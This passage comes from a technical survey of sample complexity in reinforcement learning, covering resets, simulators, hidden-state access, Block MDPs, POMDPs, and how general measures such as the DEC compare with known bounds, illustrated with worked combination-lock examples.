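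Jia and colleagues' algorithm for such classes, POPLER, has two phases. It first looks for special states that some policy reaches with probability of at least about ε/D, and collects episodes that pass through each of them and then follow a random core policy. It can ignore the other special states, because together they change a policy's value by at most about ε. In the second phase, it estimates for every policy how likely it is to get from one special state to another and how much reward it collects on the way, and combines these estimates into a value. The number of episodes is at most about

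K² × (1/ε² + H D⁶ C(Π)/ε⁴) × log(|Π|/δ).

Spanning capacity appears here because it limits the number of easily reached special states to about D × C(Π)/ε. Neither bounded spanning capacity nor the sunflower condition is enough on its own. In the hard class of locks, two policies can differ in a large share of the locks, too many for a small set of special states to cover. It is an open question whether online learning requires the sunflower condition or something weaker.

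### When optimal values are linear

A similar separation appears when the prior knowledge concerns values. Suppose every state-action pair has a known list of d numbers, its features φ(s, a), and the optimal value is a weighted sum of them,

Q*(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ,

with unknown weights θ for each step. Learning d weights per step sounds easy, but Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in 2021 that it can take exponentially many samples, even with a simulator, if there are exponentially many actions. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, observe that the construction needs an exponentially small gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. They ask what happens if this gap is at least a constant Δ in every state.

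| | Simulator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum gap | Exponential | Exponential |
| Constant gap | Polynomial | Exponential |

With a simulator and a gap Δ, the learner can work backward from the last step. At each step, it chooses d state-action pairs such that the features of every other pair are combinations of theirs, with coefficients between −1 and 1. It estimates the optimal values of these d pairs by simulating episodes from them, then solves for the weights. If each estimate is off by less than Δ/(2d), every other value is off by less than Δ/2, so the action with the highest estimated value is the best one in every state. The learner then knows the optimal policy from this step onward and can use it in simulations for the step before, so errors do not build up. With d = 10, H = 10 and Δ = 0.2, this takes about 41,000 simulated episodes from each of 100 pairs for 95% confidence.

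If the gap were 2^(−40), the same method would need on the order of 2^80 simulations per pair, and the 2021 lower bound rules out a better method in general.

An online learner cannot choose where to start. Wang and colleagues exploit this with a problem in which almost every episode ends early. It has m actions, one ordinary state for each action, and an end state. Each action i has a known unit vector v(i). Any two of these vectors are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product between −1/6 and 1/6, so m can grow exponentially with the dimension d. One secret action a* is the best choice in every ordinary state.

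Suppose the learner is in state i and takes a different action j. Let p = v(i) · v(j) + 1/3, which lies between 1/6 and 1/2.

- If j is the secret action, the learner earns p and moves to the end state.
- If not, it pays a penalty of p/3 and moves to state j with probability p. Otherwise it moves to the end state.

Taking action i in state i earns 1/8 and leads to the end state. The penalties make the value of an ordinary move exactly p v(j) · v(a*), which is linear in the unknown vector v(a*). The gap is at least 1/24 in every state.

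Before the last step, the only way to get information about a* is to take it. At the last step, the rewards are linear in v(a*), so they give information about it. But the learner survives each move with probability at most 1/2, so it rarely gets there. With 8,000 features and 40 steps, there are about 10^12 actions, and an episode has less than a 1 in 500 billion chance of reaching the last step in an ordinary state. With a simulator, 8,000 queries about the last step are enough to solve for v(a*).

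As with policy classes, the separation depends on random transitions. If transitions are deterministic, polynomially many episodes are enough even without a gap. Wang and colleagues also show that online learning with a gap is efficient if there is a limit on how unevenly the features vary over the states that a policy visits.

### What resets add when the learner knows values

Spanning capacity describes the worst environment for a policy class, but many environments are easier. Coverability measures a particular environment. Each state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy can reach it at a given step. Coverability is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, at the step where that sum is largest. In a deterministic MDP, this is the largest number of pairs reachable at any one step. Jia and colleagues prove that the spanning capacity C(Π) is the largest coverability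 any MDP can have when only policies in Π are considered.

A Block MDP is an example of an environment with a huge number of states and low coverability. It has S hidden states, and the learner sees only an image produced by the current one. No two hidden states produce the same image, so the current image contains all the relevant information, but the learner does not know which images come from the same hidden state. The coverability is at most SA, however many images there are.

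Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) show in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* that low coverability is enough for sample-efficient learning if the learner has a local simulator and a class of value functions that contains Q*. Their algorithm, SimGolf, keeps the value functions that are consistent with the data so far. In each round, it plays the greedy policy for the remaining function with the highest predicted value, then uses resets to check every remaining function against the Bellman equation at the states it visited.

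The resets solve the double-sampling problem. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1, with no immediate reward. The correct value function gives the action a value of 0.5, so its squared difference from the value of the observed next state is always 0.25. A wrong candidate that gives the action 0.9 and both next states 0.6 has a squared difference of only 0.09, even though it violates the Bellman equation. If the learner instead averages the values of 100 next states sampled from the same state and action, the correct function's squared error falls to about 0.0025, while the wrong one's remains 0.09. An online learner that never returns to the same state cannot take this average.

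For rewards of at most 1 per step, SimGolf needs about

H⁵ × (coverability)² × log(|Q|/δ) / ε⁴

samples, where |Q| is the number of candidate value functions. Earlier online algorithms for this setting needed stronger assumptions. A common one is that the class also contains the result of applying the Bellman equation to each of its members. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that Q* and low coverability are not enough online, which would be another separation.

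Their result also covers images whose background changes in ways the learner cannot influence, such as traffic behind a robot. SimGolf takes a lot of computation, but resets have already been useful in practice. Mhammedi and colleagues cite Go-Explore, a program that returned to earlier points in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and scored far higher than the best agents without resets.

### Why the same resets fail for policy classes

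Knowing only a policy class helps the learner much less. In their 2025 paper on forms of access, Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct Block MDPs with a coverability of 2 in which any deterministic algorithm that outputs a policy from the class needs exponentially many queries, even with a full simulator. This holds even if the class is policy-complete, meaning that for every policy in the class and every step, the class also contains a policy that takes the best action in every state at that step, assuming the first policy is followed afterward.

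The construction is a combination lock with images. The policy class consists of the 2^H fixed sequences of H actions, with two actions available at each step, and one sequence opens the lock. At each step after the first, the good state has 2^H possible images and the bad state has 4^H, and nothing in an image shows which state it belongs to. A learner that queries a random image will almost certainly pick a bad one. With H = 20, it would pick a good one about once in a million tries. Playing from the start does not help either, because the learner almost never recognises an image and has to guess the whole sequence to earn the reward.

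Value functions would help here, because the correct one gives images of the good state a higher value than images of the bad state. A class that contains Q* for every possible lock must therefore cover every way of dividing the images between the two states. For H = 20, the logarithm of the number of possible divisions at a single step is about 16 million, while the logarithm of the number of policies is only 14. SimGolf's bound contains the first logarithm, so it is exponential in H for this problem, and the two results are consistent. A learner given a short list of value functions that included the correct one would already have most of the information it needs to recognise the images.

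### Combining two kinds of reset

The learner in the last example cannot get images of the good state. Suppose it can also start episodes from an exploratory distribution μ that gives every relevant state a reasonable probability. An older algorithm, Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, then needs only polynomially many samples if the class is policy-complete. It first chooses the policy for the last step, using episodes that start at that step, and then works backward.

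Without policy completeness, resets to μ can fail too. Krishnamurthy and colleagues add distractor states to the lock, which the learner can never reach from the real start but which μ includes. They behave like the good states, except that the final reward is reversed. At each step after the first, μ gives probability 1/4 to the good state, 1/4 to the distractor and 1/2 to the bad state, where the final reward is a fair coin flip. A learner that starts from μ and plays the correct remaining sequence therefore succeeds with probability

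1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2,

and every other sequence also succeeds with probability 1/2. The episodes from μ thus give no useful information about which sequence is correct, and the learner is back to guessing.

A local simulator removes this obstacle. The learner can return to the same image at the last step and try each action several times. The correct action always yields a reward in the good state, never in the distractor, and half the time in the bad state. Once the learner can tell the last images apart, it can use the same method one step earlier.

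Krishnamurthy and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for Block MDPs that uses both kinds of reset. It samples a moderate number of images from μ and builds a small MDP on them, called a policy emulator, in which every policy in Π has almost the same value as in the real environment. To decide where a new image belongs, the algorithm resets to it and runs a few test policies that best distinguish pairs of the sampled images. If the results match those predicted for a sampled image, the algorithm treats the new image and the sampled one as interchangeable. When a test result contradicts the emulator's prediction, the algorithm finds the faulty transition and corrects it before continuing.

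| What the learner knows | Access | Are polynomially many samples enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class, low coverability | Online, local simulator or full simulator | No |
| Policy class | Resets to μ | Yes if the class is policy-complete, but not in general |
| Policy class | Resets to μ and a local simulator | Yes in Block MDPs |
| Class containing Q*, low coverability | Local simulator | Yes |
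| Class containing Q*, low coverability | Online | Conjectured no |

For the combined resets, μ must satisfy a stronger condition than usual: no single transition may lead to an image with a probability more than C times the one μ gives it. The number of samples is then at most about

C⁴ S²⁴ A³⁰ H³⁹ / ε¹⁸,

up to logarithmic factors, one of which depends on |Π|. This is polynomial but far from practical. With two hidden states, two actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, it exceeds 10^73, while playing random actions and reweighting the episodes takes on the order of A^H/ε², or about 100,000, times log|Π|. In a simpler setting, with deterministic hidden transitions and the ability to sample images from any hidden state, the bound falls to S⁵A²H⁵/ε², or about 1.3 billion for the same numbers. Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave open whether the result extends beyond Block MDPs, and whether resets to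 μ alone would be enough if the class contained the optimal policy.

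## What does a simulator add when the state is hidden?

A simulator adds nothing if it only plays episodes of a POMDP and shows the observations, because that is just online access. It helps if it also gives the learner some control over its random numbers or its hidden states. Three additions are common:

- The learner can fix the random numbers and replay them with a different policy.
- The learner can start from a hidden state of its choice.
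- The learner sees the hidden states during training, although the final policy has to act without them.

### Fixing the random numbers

Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, take the random number generator out of the simulator. This leaves a function that maps a state, an action and a number p between 0 and 1 to the next state. If p is uniformly random, the next state has the right distribution. In the corridor, for example, going east from cell 2 leads to cell 3 if p is at most 0.9, and to cell 1 otherwise.

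A scenario is a start state and one random number for each step. It fixes the total that each policy earns, because nothing random remains. Suppose the walker starts in cell 4 and the numbers are 0.31 and 0.62. Both are below 0.9, so it never slips. With H = 3, going east twice earns 0 and going west first earns 1.

PEGASUS draws m scenarios, runs every candidate policy on the same ones, and picks the policy with the highest average return. This moves all the randomness to the start of the episode and makes the transitions deterministic. Ng and Jordan describe a scenario as a compact trajectory tree, in which a short list of numbers represents all the branches and the simulator computes only those that a policy takes.

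Their first theorem covers problems with two actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor γ. Let d be the VC dimension of the policy class. If m is at least a certain polynomial in d, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and 1/(1 − γ), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|estimated value − true value| ≤ ε for every policy in the class.

The policy with the highest estimated value is then within 2ε of the best in the class. Neither the number of states nor the complexity of the transitions appears in the bound. A similar result holds for any finite number of actions.

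Memory matters because it enlarges the policy class. In the hidden corridor, memoryless policies have d = 2, while policies that can use the whole history have d of about 2.1 million when H = 20, one for each possible sequence of observations.

With infinitely many actions, even a very simple policy class can have value estimates that are wrong however many scenarios are used. Ng and Jordan give an example in which every action leads to a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each action has its own set of random numbers that lead to −1, and these sets are so varied that, for any finite list of scenarios, some action avoids −1 on all of them. That action's estimated value is 1, although its true value is 0. If every action used the same set, the estimates would converge. The number of scenarios needed can therefore depend on how the simulator is programmed, even when the transition probabilities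 are the same. To cover infinite action sets, Ng and Jordan assume that the next state and the reward change smoothly and that the simulator and the policies together produce a limited variety of transitions.

### Few scenarios, many runs

The theorem bounds the number of scenarios needed, but the learner still has to find the policy with the highest estimated value. In one of Ng and Jordan's experiments, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid with eight possible observations and four actions. This gives 4⁸ = 65,536 memoryless policies, few enough to try all of them on every scenario. The program found good policies with a small number of scenarios.

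The combination lock is an example with a larger class. With two actions, 20 levels and ε = 0.1, the memoryless policies have d = 20, so polynomially many scenarios are enough. Only 29 are needed if the simulator gives the reward whenever the last random number is below the success probability. All wrong sequences then succeed on the same scenarios, those with a last number below 0.5. The correct sequence also succeeds when that number is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the chance that none of the 29 scenarios has such a number is below 5%. With fresh random numbers for every run, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 3,500 runs per sequence.

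But there are 1,048,576 sequences, and each failure still rules out only the sequence that was tried. Trying them all on 29 scenarios takes about 30 million runs.

When values change smoothly with the policy's parameters, a learner can use gradient ascent to search for a good policy without trying every policy. Ng and Jordan did this for a simulated bicycle with 30 scenarios. Their policies reached a goal one kilometre away after riding at most about 1.07 km, while an earlier method's policies had ridden about 7 km. The theorem does not guarantee that the search will find a good policy, because gradient ascent may stop at one that is only locally best.

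### Reusing random episodes instead

Importance sampling also evaluates many policies on the same data, and it needs only ordinary episodes. The learner acts at random, then weights each episode by the probability of its actions under the policy being evaluated, divided by their probability under random play. The environment's unknown probabilities cancel in this ratio, so the learner can compute it without knowing the hidden states (Peshkin and Shelton, 2002, *Learning from Scarce Experience*).

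For a deterministic policy, an episode has weight A^H if all its actions match the policy's and 0 otherwise. The weight has mean 1, but its variance is a problem because it equals A^H − 1.

The table compares three methods for a problem with two actions, 20 steps and a final reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The target is a standard error of 0.05.

| Method | What the simulator must allow | Cost |
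|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Ordinary episodes | 210 million episodes, which serve for every policy |
| Trajectory trees | Trying each action from the same hidden state | 100 trees with 2.1 million queries each, which serve for every policy |
| PEGASUS | Fixing the random numbers | 100 runs for each policy tried |

PEGASUS needs far fewer runs if the search tries a few thousand policies. If the search has to try a million, as in the lock, PEGASUS needs about 100 million runs and loses most of this advantage. Peshkin and Shelton compare sample bounds for importance sampling and trees, and both are exponential in the horizon. For two actions and policies that give every action a probability of at least 0.1, the bounds grow like 10.5^H for importance sampling and 4^H for trees. The calculation above gives slower growth because it uses the variance of the weights and covers one policy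 at a time.

### Starting from a chosen hidden state

Resets to hidden states make the lock easy, even if the simulator shows only observations and rewards. The learner starts at the last level and tries both actions in each of its two states. Only the correct action in the good state succeeds with probability 0.6. Once the learner knows that action, it moves back one level, tries both actions there, and follows each with the action it has already found. Each of the 2HA = 80 state-action pairs takes on the order of 1/ε² runs, for a total of about 8,000 runs before constants and logarithms.

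This works only if the learner can name the hidden states, which is rarely possible with a physical robot but is possible with a simulator that stores its state in a file.

### Seeing the states after the episode

In the hindsight setting of Lee and colleagues, the learner sees the hidden states after each training episode. For the lock, the learner can then see the level at which it first entered a bad state, and so which action was wrong. Fewer than 300 episodes are therefore enough, as when the states are visible throughout.

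In general, the learner can estimate the transition and observation probabilities by counting. Lee and colleagues' algorithm adds a bonus to the reward of hidden states and actions it has rarely visited, computes the best policy for the estimated POMDP with these bonuses, and plays it. The bonuses depend on visits to hidden states, not to histories, so the algorithm avoids exploring exponentially many histories. It needs a planner that can solve the estimated POMDP, which may take exponential time.

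The bound given earlier, (SOH⁵ + SAH⁴)/ε², is loose for small problems. The lock has about 2H states and H observations, so the first term is about 2H⁷/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is smaller than 2^H/ε² only when the lock has at least 38 levels.

The matching lower bound of SO/ε² comes from many copies of a small guessing problem. In each copy, the environment enters one of two hidden states at random, and the best action depends on the state. Each state makes half of the observations slightly more likely. The learner must learn which observations are more likely in each state. This takes about the same number of episodes whether it sees the state immediately or only afterwards, because the final policy must act on the observation alone.

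Lee and colleagues also study problems with infinitely many states and observations. If the transitions have rank d and there are N candidate combinations of transition and observation rules, about AdH⁵ log N/ε² episodes are enough.

*Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations in Hindsight* (2023) studies a weaker form of hindsight. The learner never sees the hidden states, but it may collect extra observations from each one it visited, much as a player can reload a saved game. The paper shows that this makes two new classes of POMDPs learnable with few samples.

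The three coloured states from earlier (always red, always blue, and either with equal probability) show why repeated observations help. If the learner observes the same hidden state twice, the two colours differ half of the time for the third state, but never for an even mixture of the first two. In the lock, the good and bad states look identical no matter how often the learner observes them, so repeated observations don't reveal which actions were correct.

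### Seeing the states during training

Many robotics researchers use simulators that show the hidden state at every step of training. One popular method, expert distillation, first trains an expert that sees the state and then trains a student to imitate it from observations. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, prove that this method can fail even with unlimited data. Their example has one step, two states, two observations and two actions, and the student loses about (1 − κ)/4, where κ measures observability. For a sensor that is right 80% of the time, κ is 0.6 and the loss is 0.1.

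The problem is that the student learns what the expert does but not how much each choice matters. Suppose that the two actions pay as follows:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | 1 | 0.9 |
| Action b | 0 | 1 |

The expert plays a in state 1 and b in state 2. When the sensor reads "2", state 2 has probability 0.8, so a student that copies the expert will mostly play b, even though b is worth 0.8 on average and a is worth 0.92. An expert that sees the state also has no reason to gather information, so it never shows the student how.

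Distillation works if the whole history determines the current state. Cai and colleagues prove that it then needs only polynomially many episodes and polynomial computing time. The condition holds for POMDPs whose state can be decoded from the last m steps, for any m. In these POMDPs, a learner that never sees the states can need on the order of A^m episodes. The condition also holds for the lock, where the past actions determine the state.

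For observable POMDPs, Cai and colleagues use a different method, asymmetric actor-critic, in which the actor (the policy) uses only observations, while the critic, which estimates the policy's value, also uses the hidden state. Their version learns approximate beliefs and uses them to average the critic's estimates over the possible states. It needs polynomially many episodes and quasi-polynomial time. The earlier algorithm without access to the states also takes quasi-polynomial time but needs quasi-polynomially many episodes, so the gain from state access is in the number of episodes. Optimistic maximum likelihood needs only polynomially many episodes without state access, but its computing time can be exponential. Without any condition on the POMDP, planning remains PSPACE-hard even if the learner has access to every state during training.

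*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) identifies another benefit, which applies to policies with limited memory. Two histories can leave such a policy with the same memory but different beliefs, like the two corridor walkers who had both just gone east and seen "empty". A critic that is given only the memory must assign both the same value, which adds an error term that more data do not remove. The asymmetric method also gives the critic the state, and the term vanishes. This doesn't prove that the asymmetric method always learns faster, because the comparison is between two upper bounds and another error term may grow. The analysis also assumes a fixed rule for updating the memory, linear value estimates, and policies that keep visiting the situations that matter.

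Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, ask what happens when observations nearly determine the state. In their model, an observation identifies the state except with a small probability η, when it can be anything. If transitions are deterministic, a student that remembers the last m steps can come within about

η + 2H√S (8η)^(m/2)

of the best policy, up to a constant on the first term. With η = 0.01, 100 states and 50 steps, the second term falls from 0.51 for m = 6 to 0.003 for m = 10.

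If the environment picks a new state at random at every step, a longer memory doesn't help the student, because past observations carry no information about the current state. The student misreads the state with probability about η at each step, so imitating the expert becomes impossible over long episodes, even though this environment is easy for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Song and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated walking robots. Distillation that let the student practise and be corrected did best when the motors were exact, but reinforcement learning from images did better once the motors were noisy enough. Training the expert with more motor noise than the student would face also improved the student, probably because the expert then acts more consistently across similar states.

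The theory does not yet cover everything practitioners do. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) notes that most results assume access to the full state in training. It adds that work from 2026 extends asymmetric actor-critic to partial information about the state, but that there is still no detailed theory for learned simulators trained with such information.

### Access is part of the problem

The lock's sample complexity depends heavily on what kind of access the learner has. The numbers below are for two actions, 20 levels and ε = 0.1.

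| Access | Data needed to open the lock |
|---|---|
| Episodes only | At least 25 million episodes for a 50% chance |
| Fixed random numbers, starting from level 1 | 29 scenarios, but up to 30 million runs |
| Resets to named hidden states | About 8,000 runs, before constants and logarithms |
| Hidden states after each episode | Fewer than 300 episodes |

In a general theory, sample complexity must therefore depend on both the POMDP and the form of access. In the DMSO protocol, hindsight adds the hidden states to the observation without changing the decisions. Resets add exploratory decisions. Training with visible states does too, because the learner can then explore with policies that react to the state. The final policy still can't use the state, so these two cases call for the PAC version of the DEC, which has separate distributions for exploring and for the final policy.

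To handle fixed random numbers, the theory must also let the learner run several policies on one scenario in a single round and observe the joint outcome of all the runs. Two simulators with the same transition probabilities can give different joint outcomes, so the theory has to treat them as different models.

Access to hidden states also changes which POMDPs a learner can distinguish. Splitting the corridor's goal cell into two identical copies makes no difference to a learner that sees only observations. If the simulator reports the hidden state, the learner can tell the copies apart, and the record of an episode has a different distribution. The best policy and its value stay the same, but Lee and colleagues' bound rises by a quarter because the corridor now has five states instead of four.

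## How well do the general theories predict the known answers?

A measure of difficulty is sufficient if a small value guarantees that few samples are enough, and necessary if a large value means that every algorithm needs many. The DEC is both, apart from the samples needed for estimation, while most of the alternatives are only sufficient. Foster and colleagues introduced the DEC partly because nobody had shown that the earlier conditions were necessary, and those conditions did not reproduce known hardness results.

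### A list of arbitrary environments

*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) presents the most general competing theory. It assumes only that the true environment is one of N known candidates. Observations and rewards may depend on the whole past in any way. The environment never resets, so the setting includes problems that do not fit the DMSO protocol. Sample complexity here means the number of steps at which the learner's policy is more than ε worse than the best policy from that point on.

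Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Among the remaining candidates, find the two environments and the policy for which the predicted returns differ most.
2. If the difference exceeds ε/4, follow that policy for about one effective horizon and compare the actual return with both predictions.
3. If not, the candidates nearly agree, so act optimally for any one of them.
4. Discard a candidate once its predictions have been too far off in total.

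Returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so detecting an error of ε takes about 1/((1 − γ)²ε²) trials, each lasting about 1/(1 − γ) steps. A trial tests only two candidates. Up to logarithmic factors, the total is therefore at most of order

N / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

Lattimore and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The factor N is unavoidable in general because the N environments could be bandits with N arms, each with a different arm slightly better than the rest. For an infinite class that is compact in a suitable sense, N becomes the number of environments needed to approximate every member. Without compactness, there is in general no finite bound.

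For combination locks, N is A^H, and the bound matches the known answer apart from factors of the horizon. For POMDPs with informative observations, the bound is far too large. A POMDP the size of the corridor has about 40 probabilities, and if each can take ten values, N is 10^40. The natural logarithm of N, which appears in the bounds for revealing POMDPs, is only 92. The general bound is tight for the hardest list of N environments, but most lists are easier. Part of the gap arises because the algorithm evaluates candidates only by their returns, so it would keep testing a candidate that the observations had already made very unlikely.

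### Errors with low rank

Other theories look for structure in the learner's errors. Nan Jiang and colleagues introduced the Bellman rank in 2017. It is defined using a table with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate value function. Each entry is the candidate's average Bellman error at a given step, over the states the policy reaches. The Bellman rank is the number of linearly independent rows in this table. If a candidate has no error on that many independent rows, it has none on any other row, so a learner needs to test only a few policies when the rank is low.

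In a finite MDP, each matrix entry is the sum over states of the probability that the policy reaches the state multiplied by the candidate's error there. The rank is therefore at most S, the number of states, however many policies and candidates there are.

Several measures extend this idea. The witness rank, from 2019, replaces errors in values with errors in a model's predictions of the next state. Bilinear classes, from 2021, require only that the Bellman error be at most an inner product of two vectors, and let the learner estimate this product with a different loss function. The Bellman–eluder dimension, also from 2021, is the length of the longest sequence of state distributions in which each distribution has some error that is sizeable under it but small under the earlier ones. Neither of the 2021 measures covers every problem that the other does.

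Except in special cases such as reactive POMDPs, these measures work poorly when the state is hidden. A value function must then depend on the history, and it can be wrong after one history and right after another, so the rank can be as large as the number of histories.

Masatoshi Uehara and colleagues adapted bilinear classes to POMDPs in 2022. Their PO-bilinear classes use a link function, which assigns each observation a number so that the average in each hidden state equals that state's value. For example, suppose state 1 is worth 1, state 2 is worth 0, and a sensor reports the state correctly 80% of the time. The link function assigns 4/3 to the reading "1" and −1/3 to the reading "2". Its average is 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1 in state 1 and 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0 in state 2. The learner can therefore check values without seeing the state. In the combination lock, the good and bad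 states produce the same observation but have different values, so no function of the current observation alone can be a link function.

The function may also use the last few observations and actions, but the learner is then compared only with policies that have the same limited memory. PO-bilinear classes include observable and decodable POMDPs.

### Adding up absolute values

The SAIL condition, mentioned earlier as an extension of the argument for optimistic maximum likelihood, deals with hidden states differently. The name stands for "summation of absolute values of independent bilinear functions". In a POMDP, the error in a model's prediction of one future after one history is an inner product between a vector for the future and a vector for the history. The total error adds up the absolute values of these products:

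Σ_i Σ_j |θ_i · x_j|.

Without the absolute values, the sum would be a single inner product, and the earlier theories would apply. Taking absolute values removes the low rank. For example, the table of inner products between unit vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in the plane has rank 2, but the table of their absolute values has rank 3. With 101 evenly spaced directions, the first table still has rank 2, while the second has rank 101.

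In *Optimistic MLE*, Liu and colleagues show that the learner can still succeed, because only the vectors need to have few dimensions. Unlike the bound in an earlier version of the argument, their bound on the accumulated error does not depend on the number of terms in the sum, so the result also covers POMDPs with continuous observations, such as readings with Gaussian noise. The paper compares its framework, SAIL, with the witness rank on eight kinds of problem. SAIL, which is a sufficient condition, covers all eight, while the witness rank covers the three with visible states but none of the five with hidden states.

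### The generalized eluder coefficient

Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *GEC*, start from what an optimistic learner needs. In each round t, such a learner picks a hypothesis f_t, which may be a model or a value function, and the policy that is best if f_t is true. The generalized eluder coefficient is the smallest number d such that, for every sequence of hypotheses,

Σ_t (value f_t predicts for its policy − true value) ≤ √(d × Σ_t error of f_t on data from before round t) + smaller terms.

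The coefficient thus limits how large errors on the next policy can be relative to errors on past data. A regret bound follows as it does for optimistic maximum likelihood. Optimism makes the left side at least as large as the regret, and the right side is small because the learner picks only hypotheses that fit past data well. For a finite class of N hypotheses, this gives regret of order √(d H T log N).

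Zhong and colleagues prove that the coefficient is small for problems with low Bellman–eluder dimension, bilinear classes, problems with low witness rank and PO-bilinear classes. They prove the same for generalized regular PSRs, a class they define that includes revealing and decodable POMDPs. In each round, their algorithm samples a model with a probability that increases with the model's likelihood and its optimal value, so the learner doesn't have to solve the game that defines the DEC. They leave a lower bound in terms of the coefficient to future work.

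The coefficient also depends on the hypotheses, the measure of error and the policies that collect the data, all of which someone has to choose for each problem. The bandit with a million arms and an "inspection" shows how much the choice of policies matters. The coefficient is about a million, up to a logarithm, if the learner collects data by pulling the arm it currently favours, but only of order log T if it inspects instead. In the DEC, the players of the game choose how to collect data, and minimising over exploring distributions selects the inspection automatically.

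### A DEC for every goal

*Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* keeps the game but replaces the regret term with a general measure of failure. The learner outputs something at the end, and each model assigns it a shortfall. This covers several goals:

- PAC learning, where the output is a policy;
- reward-free learning, where the learner explores first and must then find a good policy for any reward function;
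- model estimation, where the output must predict the outcomes of all policies accurately;
- preference-based learning, where the learner sees comparisons between outcomes instead of rewards.

Each goal has its own coefficient, with upper and lower bounds, and only the upper bound includes an estimation term. The paper states its main results for finite model classes and extends them to infinite classes by approximating those classes with finite ones.

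The game measures errors in mean rewards separately from errors in the distribution of observations, because estimating an average is easier than estimating a whole distribution. The full distribution of observations still has to be predicted, which matters for the simulator.

The paper uses a sufficient condition called a decouplable representation to show that the coefficients are small in particular problems. This condition covers model-based versions of bilinear classes and the Bellman–eluder dimension, as well as B-stable PSRs. The paper also proves that optimistic maximum likelihood and a form of posterior sampling succeed under similar conditions. Many of the rival theories therefore rely on much the same structure for their upper bounds.

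### Predictions for revealing POMDPs

The one-step revealing condition allows a direct comparison of rates. The table omits constants, logarithms and the horizon, and assumes that the number of observations O is at least SA. The example uses S = 10, A = 5, O = 100, α = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and a horizon of 20. Its numbers were calculated for this report from the published bounds.

| Bound | Episodes | In the example |
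|---|---|---|
| Largest lower bound the DEC can give | SA/(α²ε²) | 5 billion |
| Best known lower bound | S√O A/(α²ε²) | 50 billion |
| DEC with estimation cost, also the best known upper bound | S²OA/(α²ε²) | 5 trillion |
| Generalized eluder coefficient | S²OA³/(α⁴ε²) | About 10^18 |
| Number of environments, with ten values per probability | N/ε² | More than 10^1500 |

The fourth row involves a conversion because Zhong and colleagues define α by a singular value, while the lower bounds use a different norm. A POMDP that is one-step α-revealing in the lower bounds' norm satisfies their condition with the same α. Their coefficient is then of order SA³H/α⁴, and multiplying it by an estimation term of about SO gives the rate in the table. This rate exceeds the best known upper bound by a factor of A²/α², which is 250,000 in the example. The excess comes from the published bound on the coefficient,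 and a sharper analysis might reduce it.

All the polynomial rates depend on structural conditions that researchers supplied by hand. Liu and colleagues use well-conditioned PSRs, Zhong and colleagues use generalized regular PSRs, and the DEC bound uses B-stability. Each condition limits how much an error in the predictive state can grow, and researchers had to prove that revealing POMDPs satisfy it. The DEC is defined for every class of POMDPs, but its definition doesn't show which classes have a small DEC. Without a condition such as B-stability, the available bound is of order A^H.

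### Why the DEC misses the number of observations

Chen and colleagues, who proved the lower bounds for revealing POMDPs, also show that they could not have derived these bounds from the DEC. The upper bound given earlier on the PAC version of the DEC, SA^m H²/(α²λ), does not contain O, so any lower bound derived from that version of the DEC is too small by at least a factor of √O.

The missing factor of √O arises because the learner does not know which half of the symbols the good state makes more likely after the revealing action. A learner that knew could count those symbols and would need only about 1/(α²ε²) observations. The DEC compares the reference model with one alternative at a time, and each alternative fixes which symbols are more likely, so the DEC gives the bound for a learner that already knows them.

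Letting the adversary choose mixtures makes the DEC far too large. An equal mixture of all patterns draws a new pattern in every episode, so a single symbol is uniformly distributed whether it comes from the good state or the bad one. The revealing action then gives no information, and the learner must again guess the combination. The DEC is therefore too small by a factor of √O without mixtures and exponential in H with them. The true difficulty lies between the two because the pattern is unknown but fixed across episodes.

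Foster and colleagues had left open whether the logarithm of the number of models in the upper bound could be replaced by the logarithm of the number of candidate policies or value functions. Chen and colleagues' construction also shows that it cannot without further assumptions. In their family of problems, the best policy depends only on the entrance and the combination. The example above has 1,000 possible entrances and at most 5^20 combinations, so the logarithm of the number of policies is at most about 39. Raising O from 100 to 10,000 makes the problem ten times harder but doesn't change this logarithm or the bound on the DEC.

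### Regret when information costs reward

For POMDPs that need several steps to reveal their state, the regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), unless it is exponential in H. The bound of Zhong and colleagues for PSRs grows only as √T, but it does not contradict this because they define regret differently. They count the loss of the learner's current estimate of the best policy, not the loss of the other policies it plays to collect data. Their result is therefore closer to a PAC guarantee.

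The DEC gives the right power of T when the regret includes the exploration. The argument for costly simulator queries carries over, with C = SA^m H²/α² as the exploration cost, and gives regret of order

(C × estimation cost)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

With an estimation cost of about SO, this agrees with the best known upper bound, leaving out H.

### The tabular simulator

Learning a finite MDP with a simulator is the cleaner test because the answer is known up to constants. The calculation below does not come from the papers. It assumes that the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the horizon is H. The known rate is then of order H³SA/ε² queries, where H plays the role of the effective horizon.

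To compute what the DEC implies, suppose the learner queries a uniformly random state-action pair and the average squared Hellinger distance between the true answers and the reference model's answers is at most ρ².

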